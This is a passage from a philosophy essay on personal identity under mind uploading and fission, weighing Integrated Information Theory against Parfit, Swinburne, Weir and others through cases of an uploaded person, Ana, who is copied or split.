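If Ana's identity depends on such a state, the technicians can't carry out Case A or Case B as described. They could transfer the state to only one new machine, by quantum teleportation, which destroys the original state. Gambini and Pullin would accept that the person on that machine was Ana, since on their view the same person can be made of different matter. In Case C, they would say that either one half keeps the entangled system and is Ana, or the halves shared the system and the cut destroys it, so neither half is Ana.

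The argument about copying holds if two demanding assumptions are true. Entangled states would have to last long enough in a warm brain to affect its neurons, and a person's identity would have to depend on those states. IIT requires neither assumption, and it usually takes neurons or groups of neurons as its units. Each unit in Ana's machine is either on or off. These states are like |0⟩ and |1⟩, which the machine in the proof copies perfectly.

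Requiring exactly the same quantum states to continue also seems too strict. The theorem rules out only perfect copies, so L and R could still share Ana's memories, character and plans in every way that she or her sister could notice. Someone who thinks this is enough for survival will still have to choose between L and R.

The theorem helps even less in Case C, because nobody copies anything. Gambini and Pullin say it implies that dividing a brain would destroy an entangled system shared by both hemispheres. But entangled particles can stay entangled when moved apart, so we need a separate reason to think that the cut would destroy the state. If the state survived, IIT would count two subjects, but Gambini and Pullin's theory would seem to imply that one subject was spread across both halves, even though neither half could send the other a message.

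## Whether the theory needs an account of identity at all

Experiential, psychological and causal continuity can all connect Ana to both halves of her machine in Case C. A supporter of IIT might ask why the theory should choose between the halves. A theory of consciousness has to explain which experiences exist, what they are like and what supports them. If IIT does that, perhaps it can leave the question of who is Ana to others, or perhaps the question doesn't matter.

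### How bad is it to divide?

The best-known argument that it doesn't matter is Parfit's. Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, asks how someone who is about to divide should feel about it. He concludes that division is about as good as ordinary survival, even though neither of the resulting people will be the original. Applied to Case C, his argument goes like this:

1. If the right half fails and only the left half keeps running, Ana's relation to the person on the left half contains everything that matters in survival.
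2. If the right half keeps running too, that relation is no different.
3. So the relation still contains everything that matters.
4. But if both halves keep running, Ana is neither of the resulting people.
5. So everything that matters in survival can be present without identity.

As he puts it, "How could a double success be a failure?"

Parfit thinks "neither" is the best description of Ana's case, but it describes the same outcome that "left" or "right" would. As in his example of England after 1066, once we know everything that happened, there is nothing further to discover, so he doesn't regard the fourth step as a discovery about where Ana has gone.

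Parfit also thinks that identity can depend on facts too trivial to matter so much. In one of his examples, someone survives the transplant of half his brain only if somebody drops the other half on the floor. The patient's relation to the person who wakes up is the same either way, so Parfit proposes that we care about that relation, which he calls Relation R.

IIT qualifies the second step. If engineers joined L and R in Case A with enough fast two-way connections, starting R could stop L from hosting a subject of its own. What happens on R would then greatly affect what Ana could hope for on L. This problem doesn't arise in Cases A to C as described, because the two machines or halves don't form a larger complex.

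Parfit allows that dividing could be somewhat worse than ordinary survival, though its drawbacks are nothing like dying. It might be unpleasant to live in a world with someone exactly like you. Both people would want to write the same book, and the woman they both love couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. But dividing could also be better than ordinary survival, since one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, and each would be glad of the other's success.

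### Can we stop caring about identity?

Someone might object that her ambition is to be a novelist herself, and that a stranger with her memories wouldn't fulfill it. Parfit replies that she is treating "Will the novelist be me?" as a question with a hidden answer. His reply won't persuade anyone who believes in souls, because it assumes reductionism, the view that a person's identity over time consists in more particular facts, such as physical and psychological continuity.

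*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) discusses two objections that don't require a soul. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but doesn't care about six-sided solids with square faces. When she learns that they are the same thing, she should start to value the solids, not stop valuing cubes. Sosa argues that, similarly, we should value non-branching psychological continuity if that is what identity turns out to be.

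Weir answers with a different example. Someone who values amethyst because they think it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably value it less after learning that it is ordinary purple quartz. The two examples differ in why the person valued the thing. People who care about their own survival because they believe it is something deeper than continuity are like the person who valued amethyst, while those who would care about it whatever it consisted in are like the cube lover. Many people probably have some of both attitudes.

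Mark Johnston's objection is more modest. He thinks it is reasonable to care specially about your own future, and that in a bizarre case like fission you can extend this concern to people who aren't you. It doesn't follow that identity is unimportant in ordinary cases. This seems a good defense of ordinary self-concern, but Ana's case is one of the bizarre ones, so it leads to much the same advice for her as Parfit's view.

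A supporter of IIT who accepts the momentary-subject view has another reason to agree with Parfit that identity between subjects is not what matters. If it were what mattered, every night would be as bad as death, because no subject lasts until morning.

So IIT can be a complete theory of consciousness without a rule for identity. Ana can also use it to learn whether anyone will be having experiences on each machine, which she badly needs to know. But if Parfit is right, she also needs to know how those later subjects are related to her, and the search for complexes doesn't establish that.

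### Whose decision was it?

Tononi and Boly argue that people have free will and bear responsibility for their actions, which does seem to require a link across time. In their view, to have free will a person must be highly conscious and able to envision alternatives, assess them against her reasons, values and goals, decide on that basis, and control what she does. Some decisions change the connections in her main complex, making her responsible for who she becomes as well as for what she does.

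They expect causal analysis to trace today's action, through such changes, back to a "pivotal free decision" made many years earlier. They write that this decision set the course of much of the person's life and made her responsible for her choices.

Suppose Ana gave up a safe job at twenty to train as a nurse, and a week after the split in Case A, L stays up all night with a sick neighbor. We might use causal process analysis to trace L's kindness back to Ana's decision. This would show that the decision shaped L, but not that L made it.

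The technicians also made a free decision. If they had decided not to copy Ana, L's machine would have none of its present connections. An analyst tracing the causes of those connections should therefore find the technicians' decision as well as Ana's, yet nobody would say that L was the person who decided to make the copy.

A defender could reply that only Ana's decision explains why the connections have this particular pattern, since the technicians would have copied whatever they found. That difference is real, but a father who decides to raise his son to be honest also shapes his son's character, and the father's decision doesn't become the son's. We need a rule about which earlier subjects count as the same person before we can say whose decision it was. Tononi and Boly assume such a rule when they attribute the old decision and the present action to one speaker.

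They could instead give up the assumption that responsibility requires identity. *Time slice agency and moral responsibility* (2015) argues that we can be morally responsible for an action without having performed it. On this view, a theory of short-lived agents can justify holding people responsible at least as well as a theory of long-lived ones. Something similar happens when a parent pays for a window that a child broke, or when a new government honors its predecessor's debts. L could then answer for Ana's actions without being Ana. But we would still need a moral principle to determine which earlier subjects' actions she has to answer for, and "any that shaped her" would be too broad because it would include the technicians' actions.

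### Guilt, property and promises

Parfit suggests that both people who result from a division might deserve punishment or reward for what the original did, just as much as if each were the original.

Suppose Ana stole money from her employer and deserved a year in prison, and then her uploaded mind split. If neither branch inherits her guilt, people could escape punishment by splitting. If the branches share it and deserve six months each, splitting would halve the sentence each one serves. If each deserves the whole year, one theft leads to a total of two years in prison.

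*Does Division Multiply Desert?* examines what the people who result from a division deserve. In its example, a cyclist is divided after being hit by a drunk driver. The hospital sends the person with the left hemisphere home to one cottage and the person with the right hemisphere to another, a hundred miles away. Each wakes up the next morning with no idea what happened after the car began to swerve. This makes it hard to believe that they would share the guilt for a crime the cyclist committed before the accident, since it would be odd for one of them to be less guilty because of someone she has never heard of.

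A full year each therefore seems the most defensible answer, at least if punishment depends on how someone is related to the crime. But the money should be repaid only once, since that is all Ana's employer lost.

L and R would also have to share Ana's property, including her one house, perhaps as two heirs share an estate and its debts. How they should keep her promises depends on what she promised. If she said she would drive her sister to the hospital on Friday, only one of them has to do it. If she swore to keep a secret, both have to keep it. If she promised to be faithful to her husband, it is hard to say what would count as keeping that promise.

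Ana might try to arrange in advance for L to look after their mother while R travels the world. Parfit foresees trouble with such plans, because the person given the duty will be just as tempted by the alternative and will ask why she should be the one to do it. But L remembers agreeing to the arrangement. If she inherits Ana's promises to other people, she arguably inherits this agreement too, especially if Ana assigned the roles by tossing a coin.

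In Case D, R is a conventional computer. It could drive Ana's sister to the hospital, and she might be satisfied that someone had kept the promise. But Tononi and Boly think that free will requires a high level of consciousness, so on their view the computer couldn't be guilty of anything. And if IIT is right, the computer wouldn't suffer in prison.

### Looking forward to two lives

Ana has two futures to think about, while L and R each have only one past to answer for. Philosophers often use responsibility for the past and concern for the future as tests of identity. *Asymmetric personal identity* argues that one can hold without the other. It describes imaginary people called Backward Lookers, who clearly have pasts but are indifferent to their future well-being and form no intentions. One might judge that they have no futures. So even if L has to answer for Ana's theft, it doesn't follow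 that Ana can look forward to L's vacation as her own.

Swinburne argues in *Faith and Philosophy, Part 4* that nobody could look forward to both lives after a split. He imagines surgeons transplanting Alexandra's two hemispheres into other people's heads, producing Alex, who will be happy, and Sandra, who will be miserable. If Alexandra is partly Alex and partly Sandra, he says, she must expect a life that is partly happy and partly miserable, but nobody will have that life. He thinks this conclusively refutes any theory on which identity comes in degrees.

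IIT agrees with him that nobody will have the mixture. L and R don't form a complex together, so no subject will experience L's happiness along with R's misery. But Ana doesn't have to expect a mixture. She can expect happiness on L and misery on R, much as Parfit's exam-taker expects to do two calculations without being aware of both at once. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the exam-taker will later remember both calculations, and nobody will remember both of Ana's futures.)

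Whether Ana thinks of the split as a gamble makes a practical difference. Suppose L will need an hour of painful repairs, and Ana can pay today to prevent the pain. If she has an even chance of waking up on L, she should pay only as much as she would to avoid a 50 percent risk of that pain. If both lives are equally her future in every way that matters, the pain is certain and she should pay more.

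Ana can think in terms of chances only if she believes there is a fact about where she will wake up. Someone who has just woken up with her eyes closed can sensibly wonder whether she is on L or R, since she is on one of them and doesn't know which. Ana isn't in that position today. She already knows that someone who remembers being her will wake up on each machine, and if Parfit is right, there is nothing more to find out.

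### A fact that nobody could discover

Many people feel that there must be more to find out. According to further-fact views, personal identity is something beyond physical and psychological continuity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such views now have a reputation for relying on religious commitments, but suggests that some versions might not need a soul.

Swinburne does believe in a soul. He thinks there are three possibilities in Alexandra's case: she is Alex, she is Sandra, or she is neither. No experiment could show which is true. In a piece on OUPblog, he writes that when surgeons divide a brain, "it is unknowable where our soul goes". His argument in the lecture runs roughly as follows:

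1. If two things have all the same parts, with the same properties, arrangement and history, they are one thing. There couldn't have been a different car in your parking space made of exactly the same parts with exactly the same history.
2. So if Alex had only physical parts, the facts about them would settle whether she is Alexandra.
3. Those facts don't settle it, because they are compatible with either answer.
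4. But there is a true answer.
5. So Alex has a non-physical part, a soul, that settles it.

A reductionist will reject the fourth step. The facts about England in 1066 also allow more than one answer about its identity, but nobody concludes from this that England had a soul.

Swinburne thinks people are different, because a patient facing brain surgery needs to know whether she will survive. He points out that it would be arbitrary to say she survives if surgeons replace 10 percent of her brain over five years but not if they replace 11 percent. That is a fair criticism of precise thresholds, but we would also expect every threshold to look arbitrary if there were no fact about whether she survives.

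The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin draws a similar conclusion, which she calls subject-body dualism, from fission. Her argument relies on a factual difference between saying that the original person is one successor and saying that she is the other. In *Fission, First Person Thought, and Subject-body Dualism*, Ludwig (2017) defends his earlier claim that the argument fails on the three most plausible interpretations of "factual difference". Ludwig notes in *The Argument for Subject-Body Dualism from Transtemporal Identity* that Nida-Rümelin also argues from the emergence of consciousness and from the way we treat conscious subjects as active.

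We can explain why both outcomes seem possible without assuming that they are. When Ana thinks "I", she doesn't pick herself out by a description, such as "the person on this machine", so nothing in the thought conflicts with "I will be L" or with "I will be R". Both can seem possible to her even if the kind of thing she is rules out one or both.

But fission doesn't refute further facts, either. Critics often say that it would be arbitrary for Ana to be L rather than R. *Must Objects Which Undergo Fission Cease to Exist?* argues that this sort of objection fails, both for transplanted hemispheres and for embryos that split into identical twins. Parfit himself allows that a soul might go one way at random. Merricks distinguishes whether fission proves that identity is sometimes indeterminate from whether it makes determinate identity implausible.

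The second question is harder for those who think identity is a further fact. Even if Ana is L, L has no better evidence that she is Ana than R has that R is Ana, so L shouldn't trust her belief that she is Ana.

### Can the theory accept a further fact?

Tononi and Boly hold that a cause-effect structure accounts for all the properties of an experience "with no additional ingredients". This rules out a soul that makes L's experience feel different, but it doesn't obviously rule out a further fact about who L is, because being Ana may not be a property of an experience. Someone who believes in such a fact can agree that L and R feel exactly alike at first.

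Other parts of IIT are harder to reconcile with a soul. In the theory, to exist is to have cause-effect power. If Ana's soul has no such power, it doesn't exist. If it has some, perhaps because it affects what the components of her machine do next, a theorist should in principle count it among the units when searching for complexes. It would be a very unusual unit, but its presence on L or R would make a detectable difference. Swinburne, by contrast, thinks that nothing we could discover would tell us where the soul had gone.

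A further fact without a soul avoids this problem but may conflict with the principle of sufficient reason, which Tononi and Boly take to mean that there must be a reason why a subject is the one it is and not another. They use the principle to choose between candidates that share units at one moment. If it also applies across time, there must be a reason why Ana becomes L rather than R, and a further-fact view that says she is L offers none. A supporter of IIT could restrict the principle to single moments, but would then have to explain why unexplained facts are acceptable across time and not at a single moment.

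She could also say that the further fact is about persons, not subjects. But if persons are extrinsic entities, they exist only for observers, and it would be very strange for them to have an identity that no observer could discover. So IIT's supporters have good reasons to reject further facts, even if "no additional ingredients" isn't the best of them.

### Why upload at all?

Anyone who rejects further facts may have less reason to want to live on as an upload. Weir makes this argument against transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limitations such as aging and death. They usually explain how someone could survive uploading by saying that a person is a pattern of memories and other traits, which a machine could preserve. This explanation relies on reductionism. They also argue that uploading is desirable because death is a tragedy and you could enjoy a far better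 life instead. But if Parfit is right, such intense concern for your own future makes sense only if identity is a further fact. Weir concludes that the standard case for becoming an upload is incoherent.

One response is to accept further facts and argue that the upload would still be you. Weir considers an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that might support this. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of your brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. You would presumably survive, because otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing you. Each later step is like the first, so you should survive them all. If you can survive a replacement spread over years, you should also survive one that takes seconds.

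Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100 percent. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would keep the brain working, but this difference helps Chalmers only if keeping the same functions preserves identity, which is what he is trying to prove. Someone who accepts IIT has a further reason for doubt, because a conventional computer could keep the functions going without forming a large conscious subject.

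Some transhumanists hope that superintelligent AI will work out which procedures preserve identity. Weir doubts it, because if identity is independent of all the physical and psychological facts, an AI could not derive it from those facts, however much computing power it had.

The other option is to accept that the upload wouldn't be you and want it anyway. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) thinks that uploading raises the same problems about identity as the body transfers philosophers have long discussed. He concedes that uploading doesn't preserve token identity, meaning the particular individual, but says it does preserve type identity. He thinks a person might have good reason to accept losing the first to keep the second. Weir, however, would rather live on through his children and his philosophy articles if the replicas aren't him.

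Weir's dilemma is a good reply to anyone who promotes uploading as an escape from death, but it gives Ana less reason to refuse a new machine. If reductionism is true, another forty years on her old machine would also give her nothing deeper than continuity, so if continuity isn't worth wanting on L, it isn't worth wanting where she is now either. She does have a reason to be careful about upgrades because, as Weir points out, anyone who values continuity should prefer the changes that preserve the most of it. A new machine that left her much as she is would therefore be better than one that made her superintelligent.
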